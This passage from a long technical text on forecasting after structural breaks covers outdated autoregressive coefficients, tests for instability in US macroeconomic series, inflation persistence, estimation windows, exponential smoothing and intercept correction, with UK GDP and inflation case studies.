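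A looser limit also allows a slower response to a real change. When the innovation standard deviation doubles, 95% intervals calibrated on the old errors produce about 0.28 excess misses per step. If the limit is √T, or about 32 excess misses after 1,000 steps, the forecaster could use these intervals for more than 100 steps before the method had to adjust them.

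## When the autocorrelation changes

A change in φ makes the forecasts less accurate after every deviation from the mean but, unlike a location shift, does not bias them on average if the mean stays at 50. Using an outdated φ can even give worse forecasts than ignoring the autocorrelation.

### The cost of an outdated φ

Let φ be the coefficient that the forecaster still uses and φ* the new one. The next value and its forecast are

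Yₜ₊₁ = 50 + φ*(Yₜ − 50) + εₜ₊₁

Ŷₜ₊₁ = 50 + φ(Yₜ − 50),

so the forecast error is

(φ* − φ)(Yₜ − 50) + εₜ₊₁.

Both terms average zero and they are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is the sum of their variances,

σ² + (φ − φ*)²γ₀*,

where γ₀* = σ²/(1 − φ*²) is the variance of the series under the new coefficient.

Suppose φ falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The variance of the series falls from 25 to 9/(1 − 0.09) = 9.9, and the mean squared error of the old rule is 9 + 0.25 × 9.9 = 11.5.

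| Forecast of the next value | Average squared error | Squared error expected when the latest value is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| New coefficient, 0.3 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Long-run mean | 9.9 | 18 |
| Old coefficient, 0.8 | 11.5 | 34 |
| No change | 13.8 | 58 |

Before the change, always predicting the mean gave an average squared error of 25, and the no-change forecast gave 10. After the change, the mean is nearly the best forecast, and the no-change forecast is the worst of the four, although it did well when the mean shifted.

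Using the old coefficient φ is worse than ignoring the autocorrelation if (φ − φ*)² is greater than φ*². When both coefficients are positive, this happens whenever φ is greater than 2φ*. For example, an old coefficient of 0.8 is worse than none once the true one has fallen below 0.4. If φ* is zero or negative, any positive old coefficient is worse than none.

A rise in φ increases the old rule's error more than a fall of the same size does, because a more persistent series moves further from its mean and the same mistake in φ is multiplied by larger deviations. If φ rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is 9 + 0.25 × 25 = 15.3. Predicting the mean would be worse, with an error of 25.

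At h steps ahead, the outdated coefficient adds (φʰ − φ*ʰ)²γ₀* to the mean squared error. After the fall to 0.3, this is 2.5 at one step, 3.0 at two, 1.0 at five and 0.1 at ten. This added error shrinks at long horizons because both forecasts return to the same mean, whereas the error from a location shift grows with the horizon. The long-range intervals still have the wrong width. Ten steps ahead, the old model implies an error variance of 24.7, but the true variance is about 10, so its 95% interval contains 99.8% of outcomes. After a rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the long-range 95% interval contains only 78%.

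### Detecting the change

After the location shift of 10, it took about nine one-step errors for their average to differ noticeably from zero. When only φ changes, the average error stays at zero, so a forecaster needs another way to detect the change.

The errors get larger, but their variance rises only from 9 to 11.5. If the innovations are normally distributed, it takes about 100 errors for that increase to reach two standard errors. The errors also become negatively autocorrelated, because a positive innovation raises the latest value, which makes the next forecast too high. Their lag-one autocorrelation is −0.33, which takes nearly 40 errors to detect. The quickest check is to regress each error on the deviation the forecast started from. The slope is −0.5, which can be detected with about 15 errors.

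These figures assume that the forecaster knew the old coefficient exactly. An estimated coefficient has its own sampling error, and models with several series have many more coefficients to check. Both problems help explain why tests so often missed the changed coefficients in Hendry's simulation.

Re-estimating φ on the whole record helps less than one might expect. If half of a long record has φ = 0.8 and half has φ = 0.3, the estimate is not the midpoint of 0.55 but

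(20 + 3.0)/(25 + 9.9) = 0.66,

because the persistent half has larger swings and so more influence on the estimate. Since 0.66 is more than twice 0.3, the re-estimated rule still forecasts worse than the plain mean. The new regime has to fill about 63% of the record before that changes.

### Instability in US economic series

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, looked for such changes in 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They tested a six-lag autoregression for each series and all 5,700 equations in which one series helps to forecast another. The published version, Stock and Watson (1996), covers the same number of series and pairs.

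A test for slowly drifting coefficients rejected stability at the 10% level in more than 70% of the pairs. A test for a single break at an unknown date rejected it in about 60%, with estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81. The 5,700 pairs are far from independent, since they all come from the same 76 series. The tests also cover the second series' influence on the first, as well as the first's dependence on its own past.

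The single-series tests are more relevant to autocorrelation, but their results conflict. The break test rejected stability at the 5% level for half the series, including all the interest rates and inflation rates. The drift test rejected it for only 20%, and after an adjustment for changing variances, no more often than expected by chance. Stock and Watson caution that the adjustment probably also reduces the test's ability to detect real drift. Tests that respond mainly to shifts in the mean seldom rejected stability, which suggests that the instability lay elsewhere in the equations. However, most of the series were growth rates or changes, so a single jump in the level of the underlying series would hardly have shown up.

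Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, reports break tests on the autoregressions of ten quarterly US series from 1959 to 2002. The tests reject stability for six, including employment, inflation and two interest rates, but not for GDP, where the p-value is 0.98. Because the tests search over possible break dates, the largest t-statistic for a single coefficient must exceed 2.95 instead of the usual 1.96. Boldea and Hall point out that the standard critical values assume constant variances and covariances when there is no break, and that most macroeconomic series became less variable after 1984. Some of the older rejections may therefore be due to changes in variance, and Boldea and Hall recommend simulating the critical values from the data.

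Stock and Watson then asked whether models that adapt to change forecast better. They estimated sixteen models on data up to 1978 and forecast one month ahead until 1993. Some models kept their coefficients fixed, some were re-estimated every month on all the data so far or on the most recent 10 or 20 years, and some let their coefficients drift. In 57% of the pairs, the best forecast came from a model with fixed coefficients or one re-estimated on all the data. Two-series models with drifting coefficients were best in only 10%, usually by a small margin. A fixed autoregression had a mean squared error between 4% lower and 16% higher than one re-estimated on all the data, depending on the series.

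The formula for the error added by an outdated φ may explain why adapting helped so little. If φ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, keeping the old coefficient raises the mean squared error by only about 4%. An autoregression with six lags and a constant has seven coefficients, and estimating them from 120 months of data raises the error by roughly 7/120, or 6%. A forecaster who discards old data to follow a moderate change can therefore add more error through imprecise estimates than by ignoring the change.

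### The changing dynamics of US inflation

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, describe quarterly inflation as a trend that follows a random walk plus noise that lasts one quarter. The change in inflation is then a first-order moving average,

Δyₜ = aₜ − θaₜ₋₁,

where aₜ is the latest forecast error and θ lies between 0 and 1. The forecast of the next value is yₜ − θaₜ. Since yₜ equals the previous forecast plus aₜ,

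new forecast = previous forecast + (1 − θ)aₜ.

So θ determines how much of a surprise the forecaster should treat as lasting. The estimates of θ for the GDP price index differ greatly between the two periods.

| | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag-one autocorrelation of changes in inflation | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| θ | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Share of a surprise added to the forecast | 0.72 | 0.34 |
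| Standard deviation of trend shocks (points) | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation of noise (points) | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The autocorrelation changed because the shocks to the trend became much smaller while the noise stayed almost the same size. The autocorrelation of a whole series can therefore change if the variance of one component does.

The typical error of an autoregression's one-year inflation forecasts fell from 1.89 percentage points in 1970–1983 to 0.62 in 1984–2004. But it became harder to beat a simple rule that predicts that inflation over the next year will equal its average over the past four quarters.

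Using the other period's θ made forecasts less accurate. In 1970–1983, one-quarter forecasts with θ = 0.65 had a mean squared error 23% higher than those with θ = 0.25. In 1984–2004, forecasts with θ = 0.25 had an error 17% higher than those with θ = 0.65. These figures are close to those the model implies. Using θ when the true value is θ* raises the error variance by a fraction (θ − θ*)²/(1 − θ²), or 24% in the first period and 18% in the second. Stock and Watson warn that such comparisons have large sampling errors, so the agreement may be partly luck.

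Whether inflation became less persistent depends on the measure. The 90% confidence interval for the largest autoregressive root, which governs how the most persistent shocks fade, ran from about 0.85 or 0.9 to 1.03 in both periods, so a unit root remained plausible. *Inference in a Stationary/Nonstationary Autoregressive Time-Varying-Parameter Model* (2024) instead estimates a single AR(1) coefficient that changes over time, and finds that it fell from 0.78 in 1983 to 0.12 in 1995. The two results are compatible because a small random-walk trend keeps the largest root at 1 even when most quarter-to-quarter variation is noise and one quarter's inflation does little to predict the next.

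Stock and Watson warned in 2007 that the process could change again. By the end of their sample, their estimate of θ had reached about 0.85, at which the model adds only 15% of each surprise to its forecast. Suppose such a model predicts 2% and inflation then stays at 6% for four quarters. Its forecast rises to 3.9%, whereas with θ = 0.25 it would be almost exactly 6%.

Watson (2026), in *Forecasting the Covid Surge in Inflation*, used the data available at the time to test whether models that re-estimate persistence as they go would have forecast the 2021 surge better. Models that allowed persistence and volatility to vary but used only total inflation did no better, while models that also used inflation in separate sectors did better. A model with a single series needs later values to tell a lasting shock from a passing one, while sectoral data can show at once how widely prices are rising.

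The surge also seems to have reversed the earlier fall in persistence. De Michelis, Lofstrom and colleagues (2024), in *Has the Inflation Process Become More Persistent?*, regressed quarterly core inflation in five advanced economies on its last two values, controlling for spare capacity, energy prices and supply disruptions. The sum of the two coefficients rose from 0.33 before 2021 to 0.64 afterwards. In Federal Reserve data for the United States alone, the sum was −0.11 for 2000–2019 and 0.59 for 2004–2023.

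This is weaker evidence of a change in dependence than it appears. The regression for all five economies allows the coefficients on past inflation to change in 2021 but not the constant, so a higher mean after 2021 would also look like higher persistence. In March 2026, de Soyres, Pradhan and Saijid, in *Is the Inflation Process in Advanced Economies Different After the Pandemic?*, still found core inflation higher than its pre-2020 relationship with the share of falling prices would predict. They concluded that more data would be needed to tell whether the change is permanent.

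### Policy changes and the Lucas critique

Autocorrelations can change because a government or central bank behaves differently. Let x be the deviation of inflation from its target and r the amount by which the central bank raises its interest rate above the normal level. Suppose that

next deviation = 0.9x − 0.5r + innovation.

If the bank sets r = 0.2x, deviations follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it later responds more strongly, setting r = 1.2x, φ falls to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A forecaster who knows the equation and the new policy can calculate the new φ immediately, but one who relies on past autocorrelations will keep using 0.8.

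In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that even the 0.9 and 0.5 cannot be relied on. These numbers summarise decisions by firms and households, who take expected policy into account. If firms believe that the bank will bring inflation down quickly, they will raise their own prices less after a shock, and the 0.9 will fall too. Stock concludes from this that forecasting equations that only summarise past relationships will be unstable even if people's underlying preferences never change.

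De Michelis and colleagues simulated the opposite change for the euro area, in which firms and workers give more weight to recent inflation and less to the 2% target. After the same supply shock, simulated inflation in the second quarter of 2025 was 3.8%, compared with 2.9% if persistence had stayed lower.

Hendry replies that the Lucas critique explains few actual forecast failures, because most systematic failures come from location shifts and the critique concerns the coefficients that describe how people respond. He adds that people who cannot know how the economy will change may sensibly use simple forecasting rules that adapt to recent data. These rules can stay the same when policy changes, even though their forecasts change, so people's behaviour would be more stable than Lucas feared.

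Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, give the example of a model of taxes and benefits that may accurately predict how a new tax rate affects revenue but still forecast revenue badly, because total consumer spending has shifted for other reasons. They accept that a policy model is invalid if its coefficients change in response to the policy under study, but forecast failure alone does not show that this has happened.

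Hendry's argument is convincing about the cause of large, one-sided errors, but less so as evidence that the Lucas critique hardly matters. He cites research that found little sign of it in practice, but tests easily miss the changes it predicts. In his own simulation, the model fitted to the whole record mixed the two regimes, and its implied responses to shocks sometimes matched one regime and sometimes the other. A policy can also cause a location shift directly, for example if a central bank raises its inflation target.

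The cause of the change in US inflation around 1984 remains uncertain. Stock and Watson call a change in monetary policy the obvious explanation, but they mention others, such as deeper financial markets and different shocks, and do not try to decide between them.

### Patterns that traders remove

In financial markets, people have a direct incentive to act on a known pattern. Suppose shares that rise by 10% in one month usually rise by another 1% in the next. Traders who know this will buy immediately, which moves part of the second rise into the first month. By trading on the forecast, they shrink the autocorrelation until the remaining gain no longer covers their costs and risk.

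McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 variables that published studies had found to predict differences in returns between stocks. Some were past returns, and others came from company accounts or trading data. For each variable, they tracked a portfolio that bought the stocks with high predicted returns and sold those with low ones. On average, the portfolios returned 26% less after the period covered by the original study than during it, and 58% less after publication.

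The first decline, before publication, is an estimate of how much of the original result came from chance and selective reporting. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit for this effect, because some traders may have learned of the pattern early. They attribute the further decline of 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had read the research. Two other findings support this explanation. Returns fell less for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade. After publication, a portfolio's returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors, which would be expected if the same investors were using them.

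If a forecasting equation's coefficient fell by the same 58%, the old value would be more than twice the new one, so the original equation would forecast worse than one that ignored the predictor, even though the predictor still had some effect. After a fall of 26%, the original equation would still be useful.

### Locally stationary processes

Forecasters can still learn from the past if the dependence changes slowly. The statistician Rainer Dahlhaus gave this idea a precise form in *Fitting time series models to nonstationary processes* (1997). In a locally stationary AR(1), the coefficient is a smooth function of the position in the record:

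Yₜ − μ = φ(t/n)(Yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ for t = 1, …, n.

For example, φ(u) = 0.8 − 0.5u falls from 0.8 at the start of the record to 0.3 at the end, but by only 0.05 over the last tenth. That tenth contains 10 observations if n is 100 and 1,000 if n is 10,000. As n grows, the analyst can estimate φ from a smaller fraction of the record, within which φ is almost constant, and still have more observations. Near any point u, the series behaves almost like a stationary AR(1) with coefficient φ(u), so the usual estimates are valid there.

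Real records don't grow this way, because waiting for more data gives φ more time to change. Like Diebold and Inoue's rare shifts, the growing record is a mathematical device for studying a record of fixed length. In practice, the theory requires that φ change little over the number of observations needed to estimate it.

Suppose a forecaster estimates φ from the last 100 values. If φ has fallen steadily from 0.8 to 0.3 over the last 500 steps, its average over those 100 values is 0.35. The resulting error of 0.05 is smaller than the estimate's standard error of about 0.09, and it raises the mean squared forecast error by less than 1%. If φ made the whole fall within the last 50 steps, the estimate will be about 0.7, and forecasts based on it will be worse than forecasts that ignore the autocorrelation.

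A forecast also requires φ to keep changing smoothly after the record ends. This is a mild assumption when forecasting the next value, but a much stronger one when the forecast horizon is a sizeable fraction of the record's length, because φ may change as much over that time as it did within the data.

### Time-varying parameters

A time-varying-parameter model treats the coefficient itself as a random process, usually a random walk:

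φₜ = φₜ₋₁ + vₜ, where vₜ has mean zero and variance q.

The forecaster keeps a current estimate of φ and the variance P of its error. A procedure called the Kalman filter updates the estimate after each observation. If the latest deviation was x and the forecast made from it missed by e,

new estimate = old estimate + e × Px/(Px² + σ²).

Suppose the estimate is 0.8 with P = 0.01, the latest value is 60 and the next one is 53. The forecast was 58, so e is −5 and x is 10. The fraction equals 0.1/(1 + 9) = 0.01, and the estimate falls to 0.75. If the series had been at 50, x would have been zero and the estimate would not have changed, because a series at its mean gives no information about how quickly it returns there. After each update, P falls by an amount that depends on x, then rises by q because φ may have changed again.

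The variance q sets how fast the model assumes φ changes. If the standard deviation of each step is 0.01, φ typically moves by 0.1 over 100 steps. After a sudden fall in φ from 0.8 to 0.3, a model with this setting takes about 65 steps to close half of the gap. With a standard deviation of 0.05 it takes only about 13, but its estimate also responds more to chance. When φ is constant at 0.3, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, twice as large as with the smaller steps. In Stock and Watson's comparison of 76 series, the models with the two largest values of this parameter were rarely the best.

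A forecaster can estimate q from the record, but this assumes that the coefficients will keep changing at their past rate. The random walk also assumes many small steps. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.01, a sudden fall of 0.5 is fifty standard deviations. One remedy is to let most steps be small and a few much larger. Stock and Watson tried this in 2007 for the changing variances of trend shocks and noise in US inflation, and got almost the same estimates as with ordinary steps.

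## Choosing the data window and correcting forecasts after a break

After a break, the earlier data describe a process that no longer exists. A forecaster can estimate the model on only the more recent data, or keep the old model and adjust its forecasts when they become inaccurate. Both approaches rely on a few recent observations, so they adapt to the break but give less precise estimates.

### Old data after a shift

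Suppose a series is white noise with standard deviation σ around a mean that has shifted by δ. The forecaster has n observations from after the shift and wants to estimate the new mean, which is also the best forecast. The average of the n new observations is unbiased and has variance σ²/n. Adding the last m observations from before the shift lowers the variance to σ²/(n + m). But these old values lie δ away from the new mean on average, which biases the estimate by mδ/(n + m). Its mean squared error is therefore

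σ²/(n + m) + (mδ/(n + m))².

With n = 10, σ = 3 and δ = 1, using only the new observations gives an error of 9/10 = 0.90. Adding eight old ones reduces it to 9/18 + (8/18)² = 0.70, the lowest error possible with equal weights. After that, each further old observation increases the squared bias by more than it reduces the variance, and with 90 of them the error is back at 0.90.

| Old observations added to 10 new ones | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
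|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 3.66 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 2.48 | 9.23 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 3.33 | 13.05 |

Comparing the formula with σ²/n shows that m old observations reduce the error if

δ² < σ²(1/n + 1/m).

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the new and old averages, so old data help if the shift is smaller than one standard error of that difference. A test at the 5% level would detect a shift of that size only about one time in six.

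Including old observations can reduce the forecast error only slightly, because the next value has its own noise variance of 9. Using eight old observations after a shift of 1 lowers the total forecast error from 9.9 to 9.7, but using 90 after a shift of 4 raises it to 22.

Old data are more useful when the series is autocorrelated. In the running example, the average of 100 new observations still has a standard error of about 1.5, so a very long stretch of old data would give a better estimate if the shift was smaller than that.

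### Choosing a window without knowing the break

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) extends this argument to regression models. It shows that the best share of old data is larger if the break is small, if it happened recently, or if the noise increased at the break, which makes the older observations more precise than the new ones. If only the noise increased, the forecaster should estimate the mean from the whole record but base the forecast intervals on the new variance. With several breaks, an early period may resemble the present more than a recent one does, which is why one might use data from the 1970s to forecast inflation in 2021.

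These results assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several practical methods:

- estimate the break date and use only the data after it;
- estimate the date and size of the break, and calculate how much old data to include;
- try many starting dates for the window, and choose the one that would have forecast the last quarter of the record best (cross-validation);
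- average the forecasts from windows of many lengths, with equal weights or with more weight on those that recently forecast well.

In simulations of two related series with 100 to 200 observations and at most one break, no method was best in every case. Without a break, using the whole record gave the best forecasts, but the other methods increased the mean squared error by at most 2% or 3%. When an autoregressive coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.7, using the whole record was the worst choice, and cross-validation and equal-weighted averaging did very well. Estimating the break date worked best for large breaks, which are easier to locate.

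Forecasts were generally slightly worse when the amount of pre-break data to include was calculated than when all of it was discarded. The calculation requires estimates of the break's date and size, which were often poor. In samples of 100 observations with a large break at observation 75, the estimated date averaged observation 62. Although pre-break data can help in theory, a forecaster rarely knows enough to calculate the best amount.

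These simulations kept the long-run mean fixed and changed only coefficients and variances. The methods may therefore rank differently after a location shift, the kind of break that damages forecasts most.

A common alternative is a rolling window, which contains only the latest W observations. After a location shift, the share of pre-shift data in a window of 40 observations falls steadily and reaches zero after 40 steps. If the forecaster instead keeps adding to a record that had 100 observations before the shift, pre-shift data still make up 71% of it after 40 steps. The disadvantage of a rolling window is that its estimates never become more precise, however long the series remains stable.

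Averaging over windows removes the need to choose W. The latest observations are in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so the average gives less weight to older data. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) calculates the effect for white noise around a mean that may shift. In one case, the record has 100 observations, the last ten come after a shift of one standard deviation, and the shortest window has five observations.

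| Method | Mean squared forecast error, no shift (% of noise variance) | With the shift (% of noise variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 101 | 182 |
| Average over windows | 102 | 151 |
| Last ten observations only | 110 | 110 |

Averaging barely reduces accuracy if the mean is stable, but it removes less than half of the extra error that the shift causes. Using only the last ten observations is much better after the shift, but it requires knowing when the shift happened. When Pesaran and Pick estimated the break date, averaging gave more accurate forecasts for shifts of up to three-quarters of a standard deviation, while using the estimated date was more accurate for a shift of one standard deviation.

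They also forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, with data up to November 2008. Averaging had a typical error (root mean squared error) 3% lower than using only the data after the last estimated break, but only 0.2% lower than using the whole record. This last difference was not statistically significant for any index. In such noisy data, the main benefit of averaging was to avoid reacting to breaks that may not have happened.

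### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing reduces the weight of each observation by a constant factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step into the past. For a long record the forecast is

(1 − γ)(Yₙ + γYₙ₋₁ + γ²Yₙ₋₂ + …).

This is equivalent to the updating rule in Stock and Watson's inflation model, with γ in place of θ, so each new forecast is the previous forecast plus 1 − γ times the latest error. The forecast is the same at every horizon, and γ = 0 gives the no-change forecast.

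For white noise around a mean, the smoothed estimate has variance σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ). It is as precise as an ordinary average of 39 observations when γ = 0.95, and of nine when γ = 0.8. Data from before a location shift have a total weight of γᵏ after k new observations. This weight halves in about 14 steps with γ = 0.95 and in about three with γ = 0.8.

In the example with ten new observations and a shift of 1, γ = 0.95 gives a mean squared error of 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the best equally weighted window. Smoothing does better because it can use many old observations while giving each a small weight. After a shift of 4, however, the error is 5.97 with γ = 0.95 and 1.18 with γ = 0.8. Pesaran and Pick likewise found that the choice of γ mattered more than the date of the break. A forecaster can choose the value of γ that worked best in the past, but this assumes future shifts will be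 about as large and frequent as past ones.

### Intercept correction and differencing

Instead of re-estimating a model, a forecaster can add its latest error to the next forecast. This is called intercept correction, because it has the same effect as changing the constant in the equation. Suppose the old model in the running example has just made the error

e = Yₙ − 50 − 0.8(Yₙ₋₁ − 50).

Its next forecast is 50 + 0.8(Yₙ − 50). Adding e gives

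Yₙ + 0.8(Yₙ − Yₙ₋₁).

The old mean of 50 has cancelled out, so a shift in the mean no longer biases the forecast.

Differencing the fitted model leads to the same result. If the model's equation holds at two successive dates, subtracting one from the other removes the constant and leaves a forecast change of 0.8(Yₙ − Yₙ₋₁). In their 2016 overview of forecasting with breaks, Castle and colleagues show that this equivalence also holds for one-step forecasts in much larger models. At longer horizons, the two methods still give the same forecasts if the forecaster adds e to the equation at every future step, but not if they add it once to each finished forecast.

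Here the forecaster estimates φ = 0.8 from the levels and differences the equation only to make the forecast, unlike in ARIMA, where the forecaster differences the data before estimating the model.

Forecasters used such corrections, called "add factors", long before anyone explained why they helped. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that critics called them "con adjustments". Hendry once asked at a Federal Reserve meeting why a forecaster would adjust a model's forecasts if the model was good. He changed his mind after advising a UK parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991, and then worked with Clements on a theory of why corrections help after a location shift.

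### What each correction costs

In the running example, all these methods amount to different estimates of the current mean. Suppose the true mean is now μ, and the forecaster keeps φ = 0.8 but uses M as the mean. The forecast is M + 0.8ʰ(Yₙ − M), and its error is

(1 − 0.8ʰ)(μ − M) + future innovations.

The mean squared error is therefore

25 × (1 − 0.64ʰ) + (1 − 0.8ʰ)² × the average of (μ − M)².

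The old model uses M = 50, and the no-change forecast uses the latest value, M = Yₙ. Intercept correction that adds e to the constant at every forecast step uses M = 50 + 5e, because changing the constant by e moves the mean by e/0.2 = 5e. The table assumes that the series has settled around its current mean and that all the values and errors in the averages come from after the shift.

| Mean used in the forecast | Squared error of that mean | Forecast error, 1 step | Forecast error, 10 steps |
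|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean | 0 | 9.0 | 24.7 |
| Average of the last 10 values | 13.6 | 9.5 | 35.5 |
| Latest value (no change) | 25 | 10.0 | 44.6 |
| Old mean, corrected by the average of the last 4 errors | 56 | 11.3 | 69.5 |
| Old mean after a shift of 10 | 100 | 13.0 | 104.4 |
| Old mean, corrected by the latest error | 225 | 18.0 | 204.0 |

After a shift of δ, the old mean has a squared error of δ² as an estimate of the new mean, while the latest value has an expected squared error of 25, the variance of the series. The horizon affects both forecast errors in the same way, so at every horizon the no-change forecast is more accurate than the old model if the shift is greater than 5, one standard deviation of the series, and less accurate if it is smaller.

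If nothing has shifted, the no-change forecast raises the mean squared error only slightly at one step but doubles it at very long horizons. If the forecaster thinks the mean has either moved by 10 or not moved at all, the old model's expected squared error in the mean is 100 times the probability of a shift. The no-change forecast is then better if that probability is above one in four.

Correcting by the latest error alone is worse than making no correction unless the shift is greater than 15. The latest error contains one innovation, which the correction treats as a lasting change in the constant, so an ordinary innovation of 3 moves the long-range forecast by 15. Averaging the last four errors cuts the squared error of the estimated mean to a quarter, but the full correction then takes four steps to appear after a new shift. Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon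 forecasts*, similarly interpret simple adaptive forecasts as local estimates of a long-run relationship. They show that smoothing these forecasts keeps much of the speed of adjustment while adding less forecast error, especially at longer horizons.

Immediately after a very large shift, intercept correction has an advantage over using the latest value as the new mean, because the model's errors change at once while the series moves only gradually to its new mean. Two steps after a shift of 30, the latest value is still 19 below the new mean on average, and using it as the mean gives a squared error of 394. Correcting by the latest error gives a squared error of 225 from the first new observation onward.

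### UK GDP and unemployment

Castle and colleagues tested these methods on UK output growth during the Great Recession, using year-on-year growth in quarterly GDP. They estimated their models on data from 1958 to 2007, then made 14 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, covering the first quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2011. The corrected models added the latest error to every forecast, so nobody had to decide when a break had occurred. Some models also included indicator variables to account for outliers and lasting shifts in the past data.

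| Method | Typical error (points) | Average amount by which forecasts were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| The same, corrected | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Autoregression with past shifts | 1.38 | 0.26 |
| The same, corrected | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| VAR with inflation and interest rates | 2.04 | 1.21 |
| The same, differenced | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| No change | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| Average of 12 methods | 1.16 | 0.44 |

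Correcting the autoregression's forecasts reduced their typical error by 40%. Removing the bias accounted for about 70% of the fall in mean squared error. The VAR gave some of the worst forecasts, but differencing it while keeping the same estimated coefficients gave some of the best, so the estimated dependence was still useful after the mean had shifted.

The no-change forecast was almost unbiased but barely more accurate than the uncorrected autoregression. Each annual growth figure shares three of its four quarters with the previous quarter's figure, so a downturn builds up over several quarters. The corrected autoregression carries part of the latest change forward, whereas the no-change forecast repeats the latest figure. For quarterly growth, these two methods had nearly equal errors, about 30% below those of the uncorrected autoregression.

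This is strong evidence that correction can help in a deep recession, but it comes from one recession and 14 overlapping growth figures. It also relies on data published in July 2011, not the preliminary figures available at the time of each forecast. Errors in those preliminary figures would probably have made the corrections less accurate.

The same corrections made forecasts of UK unemployment worse. Castle and colleagues estimated four models on annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast each year from 2009 to 2014. Correction raised the typical errors from between 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points to between 1.1 and 1.4. The no-change forecast had a typical error of 1.0.

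The reason is that unemployment had no visible location shift. GDP fell by 6% in 2008–09, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in GDP had raised it from 7% to 10%. The models for 2009–2014 related unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and real growth, and this relationship held after interest rates fell sharply. With only six forecasts, the exact differences mean little, but their direction matches what the running example implies when the mean has not moved. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, adaptive methods gave the best forecasts.

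### Modelling past breaks

In the GDP study, accounting for past breaks improved the autoregression's forecasts but made the VAR's worse, raising its typical error from 2.04 to 2.62.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, found an even clearer case when they fitted an AR(1) to monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the collapse during the first Covid lockdown. The model fitted these data very poorly but forecast well from January 2021 to June 2022. Adding seven indicators for outliers and shifts made the fit much better and the forecasts much worse.

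The unmodelled shifts had pushed the estimate of φ towards 1, which made the simple model behave like a no-change forecast. Modelling the shifts removed this accidental protection. Indicators can also describe a break wrongly. If φ changes but the constant does not, the mean still moves. An indicator for the mean fits this movement but leaves the wrong φ in the model. Castle and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether φ changed at the same dates as the mean. In their simulations, allowing for a change in φ could greatly improve forecasts when one had occurred.

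### UK inflation from 2021 to 2024

In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast inflation of 2.5% for the last quarter of 2022, but the outcome was 10.7%, as Millard notes in *Fixing forecasting at the Bank of England*. Other central banks made similar mistakes in 2022, according to the Economics Observatory. Nobody in August 2021 could have predicted the invasion of Ukraine, but forecasters could have responded quickly once their errors began to grow.

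Castle, Doornik and Hendry propose a procedure for this that uses the size and sign of successive one-step errors. They model the logarithm of the UK price level as a linear trend whose slope has changed in the past. When a forecast misses badly, they add an indicator for that month alone. The indicator absorbs the error and leaves the estimated trend unchanged, so the next forecast again follows the old trend. The next errors help to show what happened. If the first error is 1 and there is no noise, the next errors would be as follows.

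| Cause of the first error | Second error | Third error |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier or mistake in the data | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting jump in the level | 1 | 1 |
| New straight trend | 2 | 3 |
| New logarithmic trend | 1.6 | 2 |

The logarithmic trend rises quickly at first and then more slowly. After two large errors with the same sign, the second larger than the first, the forecaster tests which new trend can replace the two monthly indicators. The forecasts then follow that trend until the next large error.

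In monthly data, the procedure found four trend changes between April 2021 and October 2023. The typical errors below are percentages of the price level.

| Months with large errors | Trend added | Period forecast | Typical error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Logarithmic | To September 2021 | 0.15 |
| October and November 2021 | Straight, from August 2021 | To March 2022 | 0.40 |
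| April and May 2022 | Logarithmic | To September 2023 | 0.47 |
| October 2023 | Logarithmic, downward | April to August 2024 | 0.43 |

An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (2025), counts only seven large errors, whereas an unchanged model would have failed for long periods. After the third break, the forecasts followed inflation to its peak of just over 9% and through its first eight monthly falls. They captured the falls partly because the previous year's price jumps dropped out of the twelve-month comparison. A later article, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), reports substantial gains over the Bank's projections.

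The gains came from fast updating, and the method was no better at predicting shocks. The equation that Castle and colleagues fitted after the first break implies inflation of about 1.7% for the last quarter of 2022, even lower than the Bank's forecast of August 2021. The equation fitted after the errors of April and May 2022 implies about 9% for December 2022.

The typical errors in the table also exclude the months in which each break appeared, and each of the first three forecast periods ends just before or around the next break. In real time, a forecaster would have kept forecasting for months after each of those periods ended. For comparison, Castle and colleagues cite errors for 2019 to 2023 from Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*. One quarter ahead, the typical error was 2.3 points for a random walk and 1.7 for an autoregression, but both figures include the quarters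 in which inflation suddenly rose.

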